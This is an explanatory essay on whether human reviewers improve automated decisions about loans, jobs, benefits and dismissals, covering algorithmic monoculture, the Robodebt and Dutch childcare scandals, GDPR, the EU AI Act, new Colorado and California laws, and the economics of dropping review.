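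A machine predicts something measurable, such as default or reoffending, but a good decision may depend on more than that. The Virginia judges, for example, were lenient with young offenders despite their higher risk of reoffending. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations, and that people who want to replace flawed human judgement with machines overlook this.

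The best reply is that a court can write leniency for the young into the rule. Everyone can then see and debate it, and it applies to all young offenders instead of only those who get a sympathetic judge. Discretion also lets judges pursue aims they would not defend in public. The less accurate bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study, for example, said they put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

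This reply works only when people can state the aim in advance. Huq himself thinks that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, and he accepts that leaving a law's goals partly unstated can help it adapt over time. So the two sides mostly disagree about which decisions are unsuitable for machines. A bank can state its main aim, profit, quite precisely, but a judge deciding where a child should live can't reduce the aim to one measure.

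### When every firm uses the same model

If one bank wrongly refuses the bakery owner, she can try another. But if every bank uses the same software, they will probably all refuse her. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after farms that all plant the same crop and can lose it to a single disease.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can also leave the firms themselves worse off, even if it is more accurate than any of their recruiters. Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, of whom one is excellent and the other two are mediocre. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available. With some invented numbers:

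| | Ranks the excellent candidate first | Ranks her second | Ranks her last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The algorithm | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they have the same list and between them hire its top two candidates. The excellent candidate is hired unless the algorithm ranks her last, which happens 20% of the time.

If each firm has its own recruiter, the first firm hires her 50% of the time. Otherwise it hires one of the mediocre candidates, and the second firm's recruiter judges her independently. That recruiter prefers her to the remaining mediocre candidate 65% of the time (the 50% when she is ranked first, plus half of the 30% when she is ranked second). She therefore gets a job 50% + 50% × 65% = 82.5% of the time, more often than with the algorithm.

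But neither firm has a reason to keep its recruiter. These are the chances that a given firm hires her:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 41.25% | 38% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

The firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. When both adopt it, each has a 40% chance, lower than the 41.25% each would have had if both had kept their recruiters.

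The loss in this example is small, as are the losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate. In one of their cases, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less than they would be with human recruiters. The effect disappears if the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, and it never arises under one standard model of ranking errors.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that even in the worst case, the best possible set of hires is worth at most twice as much as the set firms end up with when each pursues its own interest. They call this reassuring, although it still allows a loss of up to half the value. The proof assumes roughly that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, which might not be true of a source biased against some group.

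There is now field evidence that applicants face correlated rejections. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

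Good screening would also produce some of this correlation. Someone unsuited to one sales job is probably unsuited to the next, so ten careful recruiters would often agree about her. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American firms, where rejections were close to independent. But that study used CVs designed to be about equally appealing, so recruiters had little reason to agree on which to reject.

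Language models may increase the correlation. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models choose between pairs of invented applicants. The share of applicants rejected by all ten rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Post-training is the further training that developers use to make a model follow instructions and behave as they want. It also made the models better at choosing applicants by their skills and experience, so some of the extra agreement may reflect better choices. But eight of the ten became less favourable to older applicants, so an older applicant rejected by one of those eight would gain little from applying to a firm that used another.

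Monoculture is a good argument for independent judgements, which need not be human. In the example above, two algorithms that were each as good as the shared one, but made independent errors, would get the excellent candidate hired 88% of the time, more often than two recruiters, or one recruiter and one algorithm (85.5%). Such algorithms are hard to find, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes. For now, recruiters who never see the score may be the easiest source of independent judgement. A reviewer who sees the score and usually approves it adds very little.

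### Rare disasters and people who stay in practice

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. We can learn almost nothing about events like this from average accuracy, but preventing one could justify spending a great deal on review. Suppose a failure costs £10 million, and review costs £2 per decision and prevents half of these failures. Review then pays for itself if failures would otherwise happen more than once in 2.5 million decisions.

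The argument is weakest in assuming that the reviewer would stop half of the disasters. She would see about 2.5 million ordinary decisions for each disaster, and the experiments with baggage images suggest that she would miss most of the disasters. High stakes also make her own mistakes more harmful. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it ironic that lawmakers are most eager to require a person where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. A bank could guard against large failures by capping its software's daily lending and halting the system when refusals suddenly rise. People would then investigate the few alarms instead of reading every file.

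Another reason to keep people involved is that somebody must be able to decide applications if the software fails or a court orders the bank to switch it off, and people may lose skills they don't use. But approving the software's decisions is poor practice for deciding without it. The bank could instead have officers decide a random 5% of applications without seeing the score, which would keep them in practice but might slightly reduce accuracy.

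### Australia's Robodebt scheme

A large failure can also consist of many small decisions that look ordinary one at a time. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a largely automated scheme, Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. According to *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* in Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the inquiry, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

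The debts came from a method called income averaging. A person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

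Before Robodebt, a compliance officer normally looked into a mismatch and could get payslips from the employer. Robodebt left recipients to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and used the average if they didn't. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that letters lacked phone numbers and reasons, that there was little face-to-face help, and that some staff were inexperienced temporary workers. The department had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the scheme at its peak sent about 20,000 letters a week.

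In 2020, the government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and settled a class action, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. In 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The scheme was meant to save money, but it recovered only about A$400 million and cost about A$970 million to run and unwind.

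Whether a reviewer would have stopped the debt depends on what the reviewer was allowed to question. An officer who obtained the woman's payslips would have cancelled it, but one who only checked whether the software had applied the rule correctly would have approved it. The software had done so, but the rule relied on averaging, which did not comply with the Social Security Act.

Some people who knew enough to challenge the rule did so. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that officials in the social services department raised the need to change the law in January and February 2015, before the scheme began. The inquiry found that the proposal that later went to Cabinet was misleading. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals cancelled individual debts because an average didn't prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department didn't appeal against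 these rulings or apply them to other people, and the scheme continued for more than two years. The tribunal was a very good reviewer, but it could correct only the cases that reached it.

The old checks would still have limited the damage by slowing the scheme. At 20,000 cases a year, the department would have needed about 20 years to reach 400,000 people. Huq recognises that requiring human decisions can restrain the state in this way, although he doesn't think it justifies an individual right. This restraint is one of the better arguments for requiring a person, because it applies even if the person judges no better than the machine. But requiring a person also slows lawful and useful schemes.

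The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, none of which would require a person to approve every automated decision. It recommended a clear route to review, published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine, and a public body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems and a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings. The recommendation closest to case-by-case review was that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt.

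### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials were involved throughout, and the result was just as bad. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefit claims, and often demanded tens of thousands of euros from a single family. From 2013, it used software to score applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to an official. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they could not check the basis for the score.

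The officials also worked under a rule that could make a parent repay the whole year's benefit for a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or failing to pay part of her own share of the costs. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. As in Australia, someone inside had objected. In 2017, one of the authority's lawyers advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

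Both cases suggest that human review does little good when the reviewers have to accept a bad rule. We can't infer from them how often human review fails, because there is no scandal when an official quietly talks a minister out of an unlawful scheme.

### Do people want a human decision at the cost of accuracy?

People often prefer a human decision-maker even when they have no reason to expect better results. For *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. They told all the students that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. When the provider was a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when it was a computer. In a later experiment, the reluctance disappeared when a doctor made the decision and the computer only supported it.

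Fewer studies make people choose between human involvement and accuracy. Ploug and colleagues (2021) came close when they asked about 1,000 Danes to choose between medical AI systems that differed in several ways, including performance. Respondents cared most that a doctor kept final responsibility, and much less about how well the system performed. The weight people give to performance in such a survey depends on how much the systems differ in performance, so the result doesn't show that people would accept a loss of accuracy of any size.

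The preference for a human may depend on beliefs about accuracy. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that Americans thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. It also seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether it would let people have their say. If so, good evidence that the machine made fewer mistakes might change some people's minds.

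Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective tool for predicting which homes had defective water pipes, but Huq reports that the city dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents. The people who then chose where to dig found defective pipes far less often. But officials had wrongly assured residents that their water was safe, and many residents may have wanted somebody to check every pipe, even if few of the digs found a bad one.

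## What do laws require of the human reviewer, and does the requirement work?

Laws in Europe and the United States require human involvement in many automated decisions. They differ on how much a machine has to contribute before the requirement applies, and on what the reviewer has to do.

### Decisions that software makes alone

The oldest of these rules now in force is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person put their case to a human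 and contest the decision. The bakery owner has this protection if she trades under her own name, but probably not if her bakery is a company, because the GDPR protects people, not companies.

The word "solely" could let an organization avoid the rule by having an officer approve every refusal unread. To prevent this, guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require human involvement to be meaningful, which means the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

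In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some decisions that a person formally makes. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given an applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused them a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could fail to get an explanation from either firm, since the bureau would have made no decision to explain and the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

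After SCHUFA, a court has to work out how much a score influenced the lender, which is harder than finding out whether an officer was present. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. That suggests the banks deferred to the score, but as with the Durham police, frequent agreement doesn't prove it.

In Britain, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 and now lets firms make most significant decisions by machine alone without needing one of the three exceptions. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Firms must tell people about these decisions, let them object, and have a human intervene if they want one. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. For a typical loan, British law therefore relies mainly on an appeal rather than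 on a person who approves each decision.

California's privacy regulator has written similar rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a system only if a business uses it to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets this test, the business must generally let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. The rules apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in revenue.

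A business can therefore avoid the Californian duties by employing a competent reviewer with real authority. That is a good incentive where reviewers improve decisions, but if the machine is better than the reviewer, it encourages businesses to add someone who may make the decisions worse.

### Laws that apply even when a person decides

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for a list of "high-risk" uses, whether or not a machine decides alone. These include scoring individuals' creditworthiness, screening job applicants and informing dismissals. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For software that identifies people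 at a distance, for example from their faces, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The duties for the listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it has moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028. It is therefore too early to know whether these duties work. Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias looks optimistic, because knowing how the AI worked didn't stop the radiologists from counting the X-ray twice.

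Colorado has gone further than the EU in spelling out what a review involves. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and several other areas. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A person who gets an adverse decision can then request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must

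- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision,
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- have training in how to conduct the review,
- not default to the machine's output, and
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

Colorado's AI law has no general exemption for decisions that a person makes or checks (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Colorado's Updated AI Law*, 2026). The state's detailed rules also presume that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it. Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) gives an example from those rules in which a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the manager's own review, but can't rebut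 it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

It helps an employer to show that the manager had expertise, authority and enough time, and analysed substantial information besides the score. It also helps if the manager's decision departed from the machine's output. This could lead employers to override the machine more often, whether or not it is wrong, because that is the easiest way to get disagreements on file. Recruiters who made more exceptions to the job test hired people who left sooner, so a high override rate is poor evidence of careful review.

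The law also has large gaps. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that, according to the state's Department of Law, the law doesn't apply to state and local governments, even though it lists public benefits as a covered area. It therefore wouldn't cover a system like Robodebt if Colorado itself ran it. The law also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, but a summary can influence a decision as much as a score can, for example by leaving out the bakery owner's school contract.

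Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but nobody knows when the state can start enforcing it. The Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the law, and that the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

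### One dismissal in California and Colorado

California has a separate law on discipline and dismissal, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader version, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision.

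Suppose that a bank's software scores its call-centre staff and recommends dismissing one man because his calls take twice as long as average. He has been taking calls from recently bereaved customers, which the software doesn't know. The legal position depends on what his manager does with the score:

| How the bank decides | GDPR, Article 22 | California, SB 947 | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
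| The software dismisses him automatically | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Forbidden | Allowed, but he can request a review |
| The manager looks only at the score and dismisses him | Probably counts as solely automated | Allowed only if a person corroborates it | Allowed, but he can request a review |
| The manager weighs the score with his file and an interview | Probably doesn't apply | No corroboration needed if the score wasn't the primary basis | He can request a review unless the bank shows that the score mattered very little |
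| The manager never sees the score, and nobody uses it to select what the manager sees | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

Colorado's law covers more decisions than California's but, unlike California's, allows a machine to dismiss someone without a person checking the decision first. As the second row shows, California requires the bank to have someone check the decision before it uses the score to dismiss the employee, even if he never objects. In Colorado, the bank can dismiss him first, and he then has to request a review himself. Of the British firms that banks refused, only about 2% appealed.

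The Californian check may not help him, though. The checker can corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce" the output, or with other information such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews and his work. A checker who looks only at his call times will see that his calls do take twice as long as average, and can confirm the score without learning about the bereaved customers. This repeats the radiologists' mistake, because the call times and the score are the same evidence. For the check to help him, the checker has to look at something the software didn't use.

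If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the bank may not use it to dismiss the employee, but it can still dismiss him for another reason. If the bank dismisses him based on the output, it must tell him in writing that it primarily relied on the system and that a person corroborated the result. He can then request a description of his own data that the system used.

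A review in Colorado is more likely to find the problem. The reviewer has to consider the available primary evidence, which would include recordings of the calls, and can reverse the dismissal. Staney reports that the bank would have to confirm his request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Duane Morris (2026) describes an earlier draft of the rules that also required employers to pause the decision during a review where possible and, where feasible, to choose a reviewer who hadn't made the original decision. The second requirement would matter a great deal here, because a manager who reviews a dismissal they decided on has an obvious reason to confirm it.

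But the bank must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If it refuses, it must support the refusal with specific evidence. The rules list factors such as the potential harm, the cost of the review, whether it is technically feasible and whether qualified people are available. The October draft also listed the value of the evidence a reviewer could examine, and presumed that a review is reasonable if someone faces a severe and irreversible loss of a basic necessity such as food or shelter.

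These factors resemble the earlier rule for checking financial documents, where a review was worth its cost only if it prevented enough expected loss. The difference is that the loss here may fall mostly on the man, whose dismissal could cost him a year's wages and the bank very little. Whether the bank has to review the dismissal therefore depends on how much weight a regulator gives to his loss. A bank that counted only its own costs would refuse reviews too often.

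The main uncertainty in California's law is the phrase "primarily relies", which the law doesn't define, as the National Law Review notes. The bank has an incentive to say that the score was only one factor among several. But the law shifts the burden of proof once someone shows that the bank used the system for the decision. The bank must then prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

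The basic penalty in California is $500 per violation. If checking a dismissal properly takes two hours of staff time at $60 an hour, skipping the check saves $120, so the fine alone deters a bank only if it expects to be caught more than 24% of the time. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which would make a violation considerably more expensive. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a business has 60 days to correct a violation.

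### Can reviewers do what the laws expect?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies from around the world and argues that many of these rules require oversight that people can't provide. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them are based on the assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which much of the experimental evidence contradicts.

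Green also thinks the rules do harm by making bad algorithms look acceptable. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, he writes that the rules let agencies "adopt flawed algorithms" and "shirk accountability" for the results. An official who would not let a secret formula decide prison sentences may accept one that only informs a judge. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, although the judge had seen a risk score whose workings were a trade secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores, with written warnings about their limits, partly because judges were free to disregard the scores.

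The first half of Green's argument is well supported but too general. Allegheny's call screeners did catch wrong scores, and the trade creditors improved on the machine's recommendations for obscure companies. People can oversee an algorithm when they have good information that it lacks. The second half is harder to test because nobody can observe which algorithms agencies would have rejected without the promise of human oversight. *Loomis* illustrates the reasoning he objects to, but it doesn't show how often that reasoning changes a decision.

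A required review can be cursory, as it was at Cigna, a large American health insurer. In many states, insurers' doctors are expected to examine a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna used software to find claims where the treatment didn't match an approved list of diagnoses, and that its doctors signed off on the denials in batches. According to internal company records, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

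That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 denials. At three minutes each, the reviews would have taken 15,000 hours, or nearly 50 doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software simply matched billing codes for routine, low-cost procedures, that it sped up payment, and that no one was refused care, because the check took place after treatment. The last point is true, but a patient could still have to pay the bill. The point about matching codes is stronger. If a denial depends only on whether two codes match, a doctor may have nothing to add, and a quick signature doesn't show that the denial was wrong. But in that case the signature wasn't a safeguard either, and appeals would have caught few mistakes, since Cigna reportedly expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

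Still, a minimum review time would be easier to enforce than most of the standards in these laws. A regulator can't tell from a signature whether a reviewer "defaulted" to the machine, but can tell that 1.2 seconds is too short to read a file. A minimum would prevent only the worst cases, since a reviewer can leave a file open for three minutes without reading it. Colorado's rules at least make the time available to a decision-maker part of the evidence. But the state's law might not have applied to Cigna, because according to Mondaq it generally exempts organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law, which include health insurers.

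### An experiment on discrimination

Reviewers who take their time can still miss discrimination, the problem lawmakers most want them to catch. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. One version of the AI discriminated by gender, and another was programmed to be fair.

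The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

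A hypothetical example shows why following both AIs equally often is a problem. Suppose an AI compares 100 pairs of equally qualified men and women and recommends the man in 60 of them. If recruiters override 20% of its recommendations, regardless of whom it recommends, they reject 12 of the 60 recommended men and 8 of the 40 recommended women, and end up choosing 56 men and 44 women. This narrows the gap a little, but only because they ignore some of the advice at random. They would remove it by overriding 10 of the recommendations for men and none of those for women.

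A recruiter who sees one pair at a time has little chance of doing that, because no single recommendation looks discriminatory. Suppose a bank's software approves 60% of men and 50% of equally creditworthy women. An officer reviews 100 files in a week, half of them from women. Chance alone would often produce a gap of about 10 points in a sample that small, so she can't tell whether the software is biased. An analyst with 10,000 files could tell, because chance would typically shift the gap by only about one point.

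The experiment is strong evidence against relying on reviewers to prevent discrimination, because it was large and used people from the relevant professions. But no real jobs or loans were at stake, and it tested only one kind of error. A reviewer who can't see a pattern across thousands of applications may still notice that one applicant's income has an extra zero. It would make sense to have an analyst test the whole system for bias and leave reviewers to catch mistakes in individual cases.

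### Who gets the blame

Even if reviewers can't catch the errors, the law may still treat them as the people who should have. In her 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones," Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blaming the nearest operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators who trusted the light made the accident worse, and much of the blame fell on them, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information. In her other main case, the 2009 crash of an Air France jet, the autopilot handed control to the pilots after the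 plane's speed sensors iced up, and investigators concentrated on what the pilots did next.

These are case studies, so they don't establish how often operators take the blame. The recent American laws also put the legal duties on the firm. A reviewer in California who wrongly confirms a dismissal faces no penalty under SB 947, but the employer might. Any blame for the reviewer is more likely to come from inside the firm. Colorado's October draft would have protected reviewers from retaliation and from managers steering their decisions. The August draft would have required employers to record each reviewer's name and reasons. That record would help a regulator find rubber-stamping, but a company could also use it to blame a reviewer who had too little time to examine the file.

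### Requiring evidence that oversight works

Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Without that evidence, the agency couldn't use the promise of a human reviewer to justify the system. The public would also have a chance to review the plan before the agency went ahead. Wilson and colleagues make a similar demand of anyone who uses the phrase "human in the loop".

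The laws described here regulate what goes into a review, such as training, authority, time and access to information, but none clearly requires the reviewer to catch more errors than they add. A bank could meet all of Colorado's conditions with a reviewer who makes its decisions worse. Some conditions might even contribute to that. According to Staney, AI "may not assist" in a Colorado review. The ban stops a reviewer from handing the job to another machine, which might make the same mistakes as the first. But in Anthropic's experiment, software caught 89% of dangerous commands and people caught 14%, so in some jobs the ban would exclude the better checker.

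Testing a reviewer is not especially hard if somebody knows the right answers. The test again needs to measure the share of errors the reviewer corrects (c) and the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly reverses (f). The bank would need to plant about 100 known errors among the files to measure c to within 10 percentage points. It would also need about 1,500 files on which the machine was right to measure f to within half a percentage point, if f is around 1%. At 10 minutes a file, the whole test would take about 270 hours.

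That is less than 2% of the time officers spend on reviews at a bank that reviews 100,000 files a year, but about 80% at a lender that reviews 2,000. Small lenders could share a test, perhaps run by the company that sells them the software, but the results would depend on whose officers took part.

The more serious difficulty is knowing which decisions were right. A bank can plant a wrong income figure in a file and see who notices, but it would have more trouble finding 1,500 refusals that were certainly correct, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. A practical test would therefore be a better measure of whether reviewers catch faulty data than of whether they predict defaults well. It would still be useful, since people seem to be better at catching faulty data.

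Business groups object that even the existing requirements cost too much. The US Chamber of Commerce complains that Colorado published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost businesses, and requests at least a year to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, says its members might have two months or less to find qualified reviewers, train them and set up the necessary records. Both groups have an interest in weaker rules, but the complaint about the missing estimate is correct. Colorado also has no estimate of how many wrong decisions the reviewers would correct, so nobody can say whether the rules are worth their cost.

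## Why might competition favour firms that hand decisions to machines?

Much of the argument that competition will push people out of decisions depends on the difference between what human review is worth to the firm and what it is worth to everyone. The same difference matters for Colorado's "commercially reasonable" reviews.

### Who gains from a review

Suppose a bank's software approves loans and an officer checks each approval. The check costs r. It saves the bank an expected loss of p, and it saves other people an expected loss of h, which is the external cost the check prevents. These other people might be borrowers who would have taken on debts they can't repay, or lenders they already owe. Both p and h are net of the losses from good decisions that the officer wrongly reverses.

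Suppose that having an officer check a bank's automated decisions costs r, saves the bank p, and prevents harm to others worth h. A bank that cares only about profit keeps the officer if r < p, while society gains from the check if r < p + h.

Suppose a human check costs a bank £2 per loan and prevents losses of £1 to the bank and £3 to other people. Dropping the check saves the bank £1 per loan but costs other people £3, an overall loss of £2. This happens even if the bank has no rivals and nobody means any harm.

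Other values of p and h give different results, even if the check always costs £2:

| Loss the check prevents for the firm (p) | Loss it prevents for others (h) | What the firm does | What is best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −£0.50 | −£1 | Drops the check | Drop it |
| £1 | £0.50 | Drops the check | Drop it |
| £1 | £3 | Drops the check | Keep it |
| £3 | £1 | Keeps the check | Keep it |
| £3 | −£4 | Keeps the check | Drop it |

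In the first row, the officer adds more errors than they remove, so the machine alone is better in every respect and delegation is efficient. In the second, delegation still saves money overall, but other people lose 50p per loan unless the bank compensates them. In the third, delegation shifts harm to others.

In the last row, the firm keeps a reviewer who makes everyone else worse off. For example, an insurer might employ someone to find excuses to refuse valid claims that its software would have paid.

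Profits rise in each of the first three rows when the firm drops the check. So the success of firms that automate doesn't show whether their machines decide better or whether other people bear the losses from their mistakes.

### What a rival changes

Suppose two banks lend to the same people. A bad loan from one makes the borrower more likely to default on a loan from the other. The rival bank bears £2 of the £3 of harm to others, and borrowers bear £1. Each bank makes the same number of loans and earns £10 per loan before these costs.

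| | Bank B reviews | Bank B doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A reviews | A earns £8, B earns £8 | A earns £6, B earns £9 |
| Bank A doesn't review | A earns £9, B earns £6 | A earns £7, B earns £7 |

Each bank earns £1 more by dropping human review, whatever the other does. But when both drop it, each earns £7 instead of £8. In this prisoner's dilemma, neither bank would review decisions voluntarily, but both would prefer a rule requiring them to.

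This result holds only if review costs a bank more than it saves that bank, and enough of the harm falls on the rival. If r is the cost of review, p is the bank's own saving and s is the rival's part of the harm, the banks prefer a common rule only if r < p + s. If all £3 of the harm fell on borrowers, s would be zero, and each bank would earn £9 without review and £8 with it. Both would then lobby against the rule, so firms may well oppose a rule in the cases where the public needs it most.

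The argument also assumes that the banks can't punish each other for dropping review. If each could see whether the other was reviewing, it could threaten to stop as soon as the other did. A bank that dropped review would then gain £1 now but lose £1 in every later period, so the threat would deter it if it valued next period's profit at least half as much as this period's. In practice, a bank can't easily see whether its rival's officers read their files.

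Speed can produce the same table even when no outsiders are harmed. Suppose review saves a bank £3 and costs £2, so a bank with no rival would keep it. But applicants take the first offer they get, and a bank that answers at once wins £2 of business per loan from one that makes them wait. If one bank drops review alone, it earns £10 − £3 + £2 = £9, while its slower rival earns £10 − £2 − £2 = £6. If competition leads both to drop it, neither gains business from the other and each earns £7, less than the £8 each would earn if both kept it.

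### Cost, speed and scale

When software makes decisions more cheaply than people, human review becomes a larger share of the total cost. If one officer spends £20 of time deciding an application and another spends £2 of time checking it, the check is 9% of the cost. If software makes the decision for 10p, the same check is 95% of the cost, and a rival that drops it can charge far less. BCG, a management consultancy, imagines an insurer with no employees that charges 50% less than its competitors and settles claims in minutes. The 50% is part of the scenario, not an estimate, and BCG says no such firm exists yet.

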